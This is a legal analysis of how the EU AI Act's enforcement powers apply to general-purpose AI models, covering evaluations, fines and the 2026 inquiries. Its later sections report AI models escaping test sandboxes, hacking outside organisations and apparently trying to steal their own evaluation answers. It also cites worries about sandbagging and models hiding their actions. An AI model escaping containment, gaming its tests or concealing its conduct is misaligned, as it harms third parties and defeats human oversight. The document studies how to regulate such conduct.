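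Article 52(4), in the July 2026 version published by the European Commission, refers only to panel alerts about a concrete risk. Article 51 has no such restriction. On a strict reading of Article 52(4), the Commission could designate a model after an alert that it is dangerous, but not after an alert that it belongs in the class of models with systemic risk, even though the second kind of alert ought to be the panel's usual way to request designation.

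The preamble to the Act supports a broader reading. Under *Recital 113* (ai-act-law.eu), alerts should make the AI Office aware of models that may need classification. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a Future of Life Institute overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also treats designation as a possible result of an alert and doesn't limit this to alerts about concrete risks. The narrow reference in Article 52(4) may therefore be a drafting mistake.

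The mismatch probably makes little practical difference to designation. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or because the provider failed to notify it, so it could use the facts in a classification alert but base its decision on either of these powers. If a provider objected that the panel had issued the wrong type of alert, the Commission could reply that its decision did not depend on the alert.

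The restriction on evaluations could matter more. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to test a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information obtained from the provider is insufficient. The Office can also test a model "with systemic risk" to investigate its systemic risks. This second power doesn't clearly cover a model that the Commission has not yet classified, even though testing might be the best way to decide whether to classify it.

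Suppose a company trains a model with slightly less than 10^25 operations, and the panel suspects that the model is as capable as the leading ones. A model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class regardless of how much computation was used to train it, and its provider must notify the Commission. The AI Office could therefore ask the company for information and, if the answers were insufficient, test the model to check whether the company had broken its duty to notify. The company might object that the AI Office was using a compliance check to establish whether the duty existed.

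The case is more difficult if the model is less capable but has an equivalent impact, for instance because very many businesses depend on it. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk only when the Commission decides so, and the provider has no duty to notify before then. The Commission would have to decide without an evaluation under Article 92, or find another legal basis for the evaluation. It could cite Article 90(2), which allows it to use its powers to assess the matter after any qualified alert. A provider could answer that each power still has its own conditions.

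At the panel's request, the Commission can obtain information from the provider of any GPAI model if the panel needs it for one of its tasks, which include advising on classification. Article 91(3) mistakenly refers to Article 68(2), which sets out the experts' qualifications, but the implementing regulation correctly refers to the tasks in Article 68(3). A request for user numbers or capability tests could give the Commission enough evidence to designate the model and then evaluate it.

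The wording of Article 90 causes two further problems for classification alerts. It requires every alert to give the contact details of the provider of a model "with systemic risk", as if the Commission had already classified the model. It also requires the panel to suspect that the model "meets" the conditions in Article 51, but a model meets the condition of equivalent capabilities or impact only after a Commission decision. Recital 163 avoids the second problem by referring to criteria that "would lead to" classification. A sensible reading would follow the recital, since otherwise the panel could issue alerts about equivalent models only after the Commission had made the decision the alerts were meant to inform.

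The panel can avoid some of this uncertainty by citing both grounds in the same alert whenever the evidence allows. The Commission could then rely on Article 52(4)'s reference to concrete risk when it designates the model. But the panel would need more evidence to cite both grounds. It might show from the cost of a training run that a model has probably crossed the computation threshold, yet know of no particular way the model could cause harm.

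The panel also can't issue an alert about a dangerous model that falls outside the legal definition of a GPAI model, because both grounds in Article 90 are limited to GPAI models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a protein-design model that could lower the barriers to developing biological weapons. It concludes that the current rules don't seem to allow the Commission to classify ESM3 as a GPAI model with systemic risk, because the Act is ambiguous and the Commission's guidelines interpret it narrowly. Those guidelines are not binding, and the Commission could revise them. The panel could recommend a broader interpretation without issuing an alert, as part of its general advice on classification.

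## The AI Office's power to demand information and test models

The scientific panel can advise and warn, but only the Commission can compel a provider to answer questions, open a model to testing or take it off the market. Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. National authorities can ask the Commission to use these powers where necessary and proportionate.

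The powers range from sending a company written questions to fining it 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act sets them out in a few short articles, and the Commission added the detail in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began.

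### Requests for information

A request for information is the mildest formal step. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. For example, it could ask which prompts the testers tried, or why they stopped testing on a particular day.

The link to compliance does little to limit what the AI Office can ask about systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess that risk, so almost any question about it is also a question about compliance. The AI Office would find it harder to justify asking the provider of a less capable model about biological weapons, unless it wanted to know whether the model should be classified as having systemic risk.

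Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act doesn't set a standard deadline. Under the implementing regulation, a provider can ask for more time before the deadline expires, and the Commission then considers whether the reasons are good enough and whether a delay would harm the investigation. Lawyers may reply for a provider, but the provider remains responsible for the answer.

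The first requests, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Article 101 nevertheless allows fines for ignoring a request, as well as for answering it falsely.

The Commission may receive some information in real time, for instance through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and it decides on the method and duration. CCIA Europe (2026), the European branch of the technology lobby group, wanted the Commission to delete this provision from the draft or consult the provider before choosing a method, because a poor choice could expose sensitive data. Under the final text, the Commission may invite the provider to propose another method, but it doesn't have to.

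The AI Office may choose to start a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests information, demands access to a model, or requests measures. This could save both sides work, for example if the AI Office learns which records exist before it asks for them. A provider's refusal to take part is not one of the grounds for a fine.

The AI Office can learn from documents which tests a provider ran and how it interpreted the results, but it needs access to the model to find out what a better test would have shown.

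### Two grounds for an evaluation

Under Article 92, in the version published by the European Commission, the AI Office may evaluate a model for two purposes. It may check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or it may investigate the systemic risks of a model with systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, but it doesn't need the Board's agreement.

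The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after trying to get the answer from documents. Article 92 sets no such condition for an investigation of systemic risk. The AI Office does not need a qualified alert for such an investigation either, because under Article 92 an alert is only one possible reason to investigate.

CCIA Europe argued that the implementing regulation should make access to a model a last resort. That would fit the first ground for an evaluation, checking a provider's compliance, which already applies only when the information the AI Office has requested is insufficient. But it would have added a condition to the second ground, investigating systemic risks. If the AI Office suspected that a model could take down a power grid, it would have had to request information from the provider before testing the model. The final regulation doesn't contain the phrase "last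 resort".

Suppose a provider reports a score of 48% on a set of cyber tasks and gives few details of its elicitation. To check compliance, the AI Office would first ask for the prompts, tools and training that the testers used. If the records did not show whether the tests met the state of the art, it could run its own tests. To investigate the risk, it could test the model without first asking for records and try to raise the score.

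It is less clear whether the AI Office can test a model before release. The legal definition of a GPAI model excludes models in research or development that have not yet reached the market, so a provider might object that Article 92 doesn't apply yet. The AI Office could reply that the Act imposes duties before release, such as notifying the Commission when a training run will cross the computation threshold.

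### The access decision

To get access, the Commission adopts a decision. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusal. Article 92 refers to access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's implementing regulation lists several kinds of access, which would let testers do different things:

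- Through an API, they can send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would.
- With the weights (the model's parameters), they can train the model further and study its internal activity.
- Source code can show how the software around the model works.
- Access to the hosting infrastructure can show how the provider runs and isolates the model.
- If they can inspect and modify the system state during an interaction, they can interrupt a session and change the conditions under which the model continues.
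- Internal access can extend to everything the provider's employees can use, and the regulation doesn't treat even this as the limit.

The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The decision specifies the means, tools, components and conditions, and it can set minimum standards for the model's performance, its latency (the delay before it responds) and its throughput (how much work it can handle at once). Such standards matter when a model works on a test task for hours. If testers needed 500 long runs and the provider's interface allowed only three a day, the evaluation would take more than five months. Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation.

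Deep access matters most when testers suspect that a model is hiding what it can do. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the list for this reason. The paper cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR acknowledged that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", and it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. An AI Office restricted to API access would have the same difficulty.

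BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected most sharply. It asked the Commission to remove source code and third-party access to weights from the list. The request about source code had little chance of succeeding, because Article 92 itself names source code and an implementing regulation cannot amend the Act.

The argument about weights is stronger, because anyone who steals the weights of a leading model can run it without safeguards and retrain it for other purposes. A careless evaluation could therefore itself create a systemic risk. BSA added that mandatory access would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or hostile aims. It noted that the Code of Practice lets signatories offer outside researchers access through an API or on secure hardware instead, and proposed that the Commission accept similar arrangements.

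The comparison with the Code has limits, because the Code's rule covers outside researchers whom a company admits after release, while the AI Office has to check the company itself. The Commission sets the conditions of access in its decision, so it could have testers work with the weights on the provider's own machines instead of taking a copy, though the regulation doesn't require this.

BSA also asked for "inspect and modify" to be changed to "inspect", because it feared that officials could alter a live model. The final text keeps "modify" but applies the power to the system state "during interaction with the model", which suggests that officials would make changes within a test session. Testing a separate copy of the model would remove most of the danger to customers.

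Another association, the Dutch-based AI & Partners, criticised the reference to employees' access for a different reason, according to PPC Land (2026). It argued that the standard would vary between companies, since one that tightly restricted its own staff's access could offer the Commission less than a careless one. AI & Partners proposed limiting access to what was necessary and proportionate to the objectives. The Commission adopted a looser version of this, requiring "appropriate" access, and clarified that its access can exceed that of employees.

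BSA pointed out that many providers run their models on other companies' cloud services and may have no right to give the Commission access to them. The final text leaves this unsettled, referring only to the infrastructure used for hosting the model. Access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is also unsettled because they may run on thousands of machines that the provider doesn't control. In that case, however, the AI Office can download the model and test it on its own hardware.

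Uuk asked the Commission to state that testers could examine a model both with its safeguards and before the provider applied them. The regulation doesn't mention the version without safeguards, but the Commission can demand access to it if some of the provider's employees can use it. A filter that blocks every dangerous question could also count as a constraint that impedes the evaluation.

### Switching off the provider's logs

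Companies normally log who uses their systems and what those users do. The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The provider could otherwise use the logs to learn which risks the AI Office was investigating. Uuk warned that the provider might also adapt the model's behaviour in response to the tests.

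CCIA Europe objected that disabling logs would conflict with the provider's duty under Article 55 to protect its model. Security teams use logs to detect intruders, and other laws may require companies to keep them. BSA complained that a provider without logs could not verify that officials had used their access only for the stated purpose. It suggested that both sides agree on a logging protocol in advance.

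Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft power to "disable and remove" logging measures. The final text allows the Commission to have them disabled, but not removed. A provider therefore does not have to dismantle its logging system, but it might still be unable to see what the testers do during the evaluation.

BSA's proposal deserves more than this, because if weights leaked during an evaluation, both sides would need a record to trace the leak. The Commission could keep its own log, or have a neutral party keep one that the provider could consult only after an incident. The words "to the extent necessary" allow either solution, and they should rule out switching off logs that don't reveal the tests.

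### Experts who test on the Commission's behalf

AI Office staff can run the tests themselves, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The provider does not select these experts, as it does the external evaluators under the Code. The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest with selection criteria, and it can use such a call to build a standing list from which it later picks experts without running another selection. It can also buy an evaluation through the EU's normal procurement procedure or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

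A standing list or a direct appointment would save time when a dangerous model is already on sale. CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments, arguing that the panel's job is to warn and advise and that its members might not test a model impartially. An expert who voted for an alert might hope that the tests would confirm it. But Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel, so excluding all members would have narrowed the Act. The Commission could still avoid appointing those who led the work on the alert.

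Appointed experts must meet the same criteria as panel members. In assessing their independence from providers, the Commission must take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- any earlier appointment to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

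The reference to shared ownership and governance suggests that an expert can be an organisation as well as a person. If an AI company paid an evaluation organisation to test a model nine months ago, the Commission must "take into account" that contract but could still find the organisation independent.

Uuk compared the draft with the rules of two other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and its rules also cover advisory roles without a contract or pay. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests over five years. The draft focused on contracts over 12 months, so it could miss research grants, free computing access or a seat on an advisory board.

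Uuk proposed a remedy that would be unusually lenient at first. Until 2 August 2028, people could move directly from an AI company to an evaluation, provided they had no current ties. This would help the Commission recruit people who know how the models work. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert. For the two years before those 12 months, the Commission would consider only ties to the provider under evaluation. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after their appointment before joining an AI company.

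The Commission accepted some of Uuk's other suggestions. Every appointed expert must now declare their interests, as panel members do, and the Commission may end an appointment if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence. The look-back period became "at least" 12 months, so the Commission can examine older contracts. But the regulation sets no waiting period after an appointment, so an expert could take a job at a company soon after testing its model.

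A provider can now submit reasoned observations if it believes that an expert doesn't meet the criteria. CCIA Europe had complained that providers could not object to an expert, even though they might know about ties to a competitor or an old lawsuit that the Commission had missed.

This lets the provider object to an expert but not veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss an expert because of the provider's observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria. A provider with good but inconclusive evidence might do better to argue that circumstances have changed since the appointment, because that ground requires only serious doubt. The regulation's rule on dismissal mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4 of Article 3, but the right to submit them is in paragraph 5.

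Experts must keep business secrets confidential and commit to suitable security protocols throughout their appointment. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have such protocols or access to them. CCIA Europe had wanted the Commission to verify this as a strict condition and to make experts delete all data afterwards, but the final text has no express deletion rule. CCIA Europe also worried that an expert who examined several competitors might leak secrets from one to another. The Commission must take earlier appointments into account, but it can still use the same expert again, which would help it compare models.

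### Measures after an investigation

If an investigation confirms a problem, the Commission can request measures from the provider where "necessary and appropriate". *Article 93* divides these measures into three groups with different conditions.

| Provision | Measure | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 93(1)(a) | Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| Article 93(1)(b) | Mitigation, such as stronger safeguards | An Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
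| Article 93(1)(c) | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None |

Point (a) covers the general duties of GPAI providers and the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative, but it omits Article 55. The Commission can therefore use point (a) to ask a provider to correct its copyright policy, but not its risk assessment.

Article 93 gives the Commission no direct way to ask a company for a better assessment of its model. Suppose a company has barely tested its new model for cyber offence, and the AI Office's own tests then find nothing alarming. The company has probably broken Article 55, but the test results give the Commission no reason to demand mitigation, and withdrawing the model would be disproportionate. The Commission could fine the company for the infringement, and the prospect of a fine might persuade the company to redo the assessment.

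It is also odd that the text requires the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting stronger safeguards but lets it request a recall, a harsher measure, without any evaluation. This makes some sense, because an emergency may leave no time for tests. A provider would still argue that a recall without tests was neither necessary nor appropriate if testing had been feasible. The condition in point (b) could also delay modest improvements, because the Commission must evaluate the model before it can formally request a repair, even if outsiders have already demonstrated an obvious weakness.

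Withdrawal works best for a model that the provider runs on its own servers, because the provider can switch off access. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the provider could stop distributing it and warn users, but it could not retrieve their copies.

All these measures are requests. A provider that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101, but Article 93 doesn't let officials switch off the model themselves.

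### Binding commitments

The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue before it requests measures. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by a decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For instance, a company might promise to restrict a cyber capability to verified security professionals. The company would avoid a longer dispute, and the restriction might take effect sooner than through a contested request.

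The provision covers commitments "to implement mitigation measures", so it applies more clearly to a promise of better safeguards than to a promise of better tests. It also doesn't specify any independent check on whether the provider keeps its commitments. The AI Office could ask for progress reports as part of the commitments or request information later.

Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission might treat it as a failure to comply with a requested measure, but the provider could object that it had offered the measure before any request. The implementing regulation provides a safer route, because it lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings that could have led to a fine if the provider breaks binding commitments. The Commission can also reopen them if measures prove ineffective, if its decision rested on incomplete or misleading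 information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

CCIA Europe feared that this would leave providers permanently uncertain, and asked the Commission to reopen cases only on significant new evidence. The draft allowed reopening "at any time". The final text omits those words, but its list of reasons for reopening a case still follows the word "including", so the Commission could rely on reasons not listed. Some flexibility is hard to avoid, because a new tool or a newly discovered prompt can make an old model more dangerous.

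### Interim measures and the dispute over their legal basis

Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The measures can include preventing a provider from making a model available on the market.

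Uuk strongly supported this power, since a failure in one model can quickly affect the many businesses that build on it. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete it, arguing that the Act allows interim measures for AI systems but not for GPAI models. An implementing regulation may only fill in the details of the law it implements.

The objection is serious because the Commission based the regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A power to block a product doesn't look like either. The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 93 already lets it request restriction or withdrawal without an evaluation, so the regulation only provides an urgent procedure for something the Act permits. But Article 93 refers to requests while the regulation refers to orders, and the EU courts may have to decide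 whether that difference matters.

The sanction for breaching an interim order is also uncertain. Article 101 lists failure to comply with a measure under Article 93 as a ground for a fine but doesn't mention interim orders. The Commission could link the order to Article 93 or fine the provider for the underlying infringement.

CCIA Europe asked that the regulation at least require a "direct and immediate" risk and give providers a right to be heard. The Commission added neither to the provision on interim measures. Providers may still have procedural rights. An article of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, applies Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation to GPAI providers, with the necessary adjustments. CCIA Europe took its proposed right to be heard from Article 18.

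Uuk had the opposite worry, that the power was too narrow, and asked the Commission to confirm that the power covered models already on sale and to allow interim measures after proceedings had opened. The final text does neither explicitly. Preventing a company from making a model available would naturally include stopping further supply, so existing models are probably covered. Once proceedings open, however, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93, so it has a reason to decide on any urgent order beforehand, possibly on weaker evidence.

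### Fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to answer a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

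The requirement of intent or negligence protects a provider that worked carefully but still missed a risk, though it gives less protection to a provider that did not look for risks.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could be fined up to €6 billion. A company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is one and a half times its annual turnover.

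Small providers of GPAI models therefore face a much higher maximum fine, relative to turnover, than large ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* gives the same two figures for breaches of many duties concerning AI systems, but Sorena, a compliance vendor, notes that the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would face a maximum fine of €300,000 for breaching such a duty, but €15 million if it provided a GPAI model and broke Article 53.

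These are maximums, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also consider commitments made under Article 93 and in codes of practice, which gives providers another reason to sign the Code. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so an appeal carries some risk.

Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally grow each day a company fails to comply. Uuk pointed out that neither the Act nor the draft regulation specified when the Commission could impose them on GPAI providers, or how high they could be. The final regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits but provides no grounds, procedure or rate. Without a clear legal basis, the Commission would probably struggle to use them.

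*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new Article 75c provides for periodic penalties alongside fines in cases involving the AI systems that the AI Office has supervised since the Digital Omnibus. A company that withheld information about its chatbot could therefore face a penalty that rises daily, but if it withheld access to the model inside the chatbot, the Commission would have to prepare an ordinary fine. That takes time, during which the provider might keep selling the model or replace it with a new one.

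### The right to reply

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to submit written observations. The Commission can ignore observations that arrive late. They may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each. Annexes don't count toward this limit if they only supply evidence and are proportionate in number and length.

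The draft had set a minimum of 14 days. CCIA Europe asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission settled on 21 days, but a provider can request an extension. A few weeks may be enough for a dispute about a missing document, but is short for one about whether a model can help build a weapon. The provider might want to repeat the AI Office's tests, and under the Code 20 business days is a normal length for a single evaluation. The Commission would do well to set a longer period in such cases.

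BSA asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both standard in EU competition cases, but the final regulation provides for neither. An oral hearing might be useful when the parties disagree about how to interpret a test, because each side's experts could question the other's assumptions directly.

### Access to the file

A provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider can see the rest of the file, normally without redactions, but they may not pass its contents on to the provider. If they take a job with the provider or another company in the same markets during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must inform the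 Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

This protects third parties whose documents are in the file, such as a rival company or a business that complained about the model. It also means that a provider's own engineers may never see some of the evidence. If the file contained a competitor's unpublished method for getting around safeguards, the provider would need an outside expert who understood both the method and the model. CCIA Europe still considered the access too broad because the file might contain source code and trade secrets, and it asked the Commission to limit access to people who needed the information.

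In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from outside advisers, if disclosing it would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the defence. The provider cannot access the internal documents of the scientific panel, the Commission, the AI Board, the Advisory Forum or national authorities.

The exception for information that the Commission needs to prove an infringement favours the Commission. If a panel member wrote a memo doubting the case against a provider, the Commission would not have to disclose it, even if the provider asked for it. It is less clear whether a provider would see an appointed expert's report. The provider would receive the report if the preliminary findings mentioned it. But if the findings relied on one expert and left out another who had found no danger, the Commission might argue that the second expert's report was an internal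 document. A provider should be able to contest that, because the report is evidence about the model and could change the outcome.

### Time limits for fines

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the period starts when the conduct ends. Any step in the Commission's investigation restarts the period, including a request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. But the period ends after ten years at the latest, not counting time when a case is before the Court of Justice.

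If a provider gave a misleading answer on 1 September 2026, the Commission would at first have until 1 September 2031 to fine it. A new request for information on 1 March 2031 would extend the deadline to 1 March 2036. A further request in 2035 would restart the period, but the ten-year limit would end it on 1 September 2036.

CCIA Europe wanted an exhaustive list of the steps that affect the deadline, and proposed that these steps pause the period instead of restarting it. Uuk thought the five-year framework was appropriate and noted that it follows EU competition law and the EU's rules for large digital platforms. The Commission kept its approach. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

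### What the consultation changed

The consultation ran from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission kept almost all the access powers that the industry groups had opposed and made most of its concessions on procedure and the choice of experts.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
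|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Scope of access | A broad list, including employees' access | A similar list, but access must be appropriate to the objectives |
| Provider's logs | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" |
| Experts' past contracts | 12 months | At least 12 months |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
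| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal right | Reasoned observations |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Those words removed |

The final text leaves out some of the Future of Life Institute's requests. Uuk wanted the regulation to set evaluation periods that match a model's complexity and risk, because hurried testers can miss abilities that take time to draw out. The Commission can still set suitable periods case by case. Uuk also asked it to treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default. A business that depends on a model may fear higher prices or worse access if the provider learns that it complained. The final text protects confidential information in general but has no specific rule on complainants, who would have to argue that their identity counts as confidential information.

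The regulation also did not adopt the paper's request for publicity. It does not require anyone to publish a summary of an evaluation, and it gives civil society groups and independent researchers no formal way to submit evidence during proceedings, though they can write to the AI Office informally. The AI Office could test a model, find a serious weakness and accept binding commitments to repair it, and the regulation would not require it to tell the businesses that had built products on that model.

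## The first inquiries and the AI Office's capacity

The AI Office began using its enforcement powers within weeks of receiving them. By early December 2026 it had questioned more than 30 companies. It had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. No public source records a stronger step than a request for information.

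### The requests of August 2026

The first formal requests went out on 24 August. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, reports more than 30 recipients. Virkkunen confirmed that they included Chinese companies, but the Commission has not named them.

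Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, found the AI Office very cooperative before August. The requests show that the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models count as GPAI models and pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expects them to have signed the Code or found another way to comply.

Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Since the Code's drafters expected no more than about 15 such providers, many recipients probably received only the general questions.

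The requests covered three main topics. One was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists the others as independent external testing and monitoring after release. The Commission later asked about transparency and copyright too, and separately pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

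The questions about external testing could be especially useful because answers from many companies could show whether they all rely on the same few evaluators, or how often they claim an exemption. A Model Report shows only whom one company chose to evaluate one model.

The answers are still the companies' own accounts. Soares quotes Uuk calling the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

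### The incidents during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Google reported a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies.

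OpenAI and Anthropic made these disclosures just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so in a later dispute a company might argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date. The Commission could reply that the duties already applied, or rely on failures that continued afterwards.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts separate from the EU's scientific panel, examined the Hugging Face breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The UN panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

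These two explanations call for different checks. The AI Office could check a company's records, such as its network settings and access logs, for signs of poor security. To find out whether a model tends to break instructions, the Office would probably have to test it.

Another incident exposed a weakness in the reporting system. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the AI Act required. The AI Office depends heavily on such reports because a provider may be the only party that knows its model caused an intrusion.

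### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first took a firmer tone in public. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

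Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

Virkkunen had discussed the incidents with the scientific panel at its special meeting on 9 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices remained inadequate. They were also concerned that many incidents might go unreported and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives.

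After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The European Commission lists three subjects:

- all instances in which models breached containment;
- whether the incidents affected the EU;
- what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices as a result.

The Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

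The first question covers much more than the incidents already in the news. If a company left out a breach that later came to light, the Commission could fine it for giving incomplete information. The Commission might be able to do so even if the Act did not apply to the test, provided it was entitled to ask the question.

The question about changes bears on the companies' validity arguments. If a provider had judged the risk of loss of control acceptable partly because its test environments were secure, an escape would undermine that reasoning. The provider would then have to explain why its conclusion still held or what it had done to restore the protection.

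Public accounts leave some doubt about how many rounds of questions the companies received. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October, while Uuk reported in late November that the Commission had asked for additional information.

### The position in early December

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or delay them until January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

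| Step | Publicly known position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | Sent to both companies; the Commission is assessing the replies |
| Qualified alert from the scientific panel | None announced |
| Evaluation of a model by the AI Office | None announced |
| Proceedings that could lead to a fine | Not open; in preparation, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | None announced |

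The panel could have issued an alert confidentially. It may have had little reason to, because the AI Office was already using its powers.

The evidence that no evaluation had begun by mid-November is slightly better, because the AI Office would first have had to consult the AI Board. The Board discussed recent AI incidents on 18 November and heard from the panel's chair, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) doesn't mention a consultation about an evaluation. The AI Office might have consulted the Board in writing, or the Commission might have left the consultation out of its summary. The Board's next meeting isn't due until early March 2027, so an evaluation before then would probably require a consultation outside the regular meetings.

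### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The inquiry raised the question of how the Act applies during development, which lawyers and companies had been asking for more than a year. *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) listed it among the unresolved issues in April 2025. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argued that the law, despite its exceptions for research, often fails to account for how AI researchers work.

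Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before someone places it on the market or puts it into service. On the plainest reading, the exclusion covers a company's testing of an unreleased model on its own computers. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considered it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service.

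The AI Act is product legislation, focused on when a product reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Some of the remedies fit such models badly, since a company can't recall a model it has never supplied to anyone.

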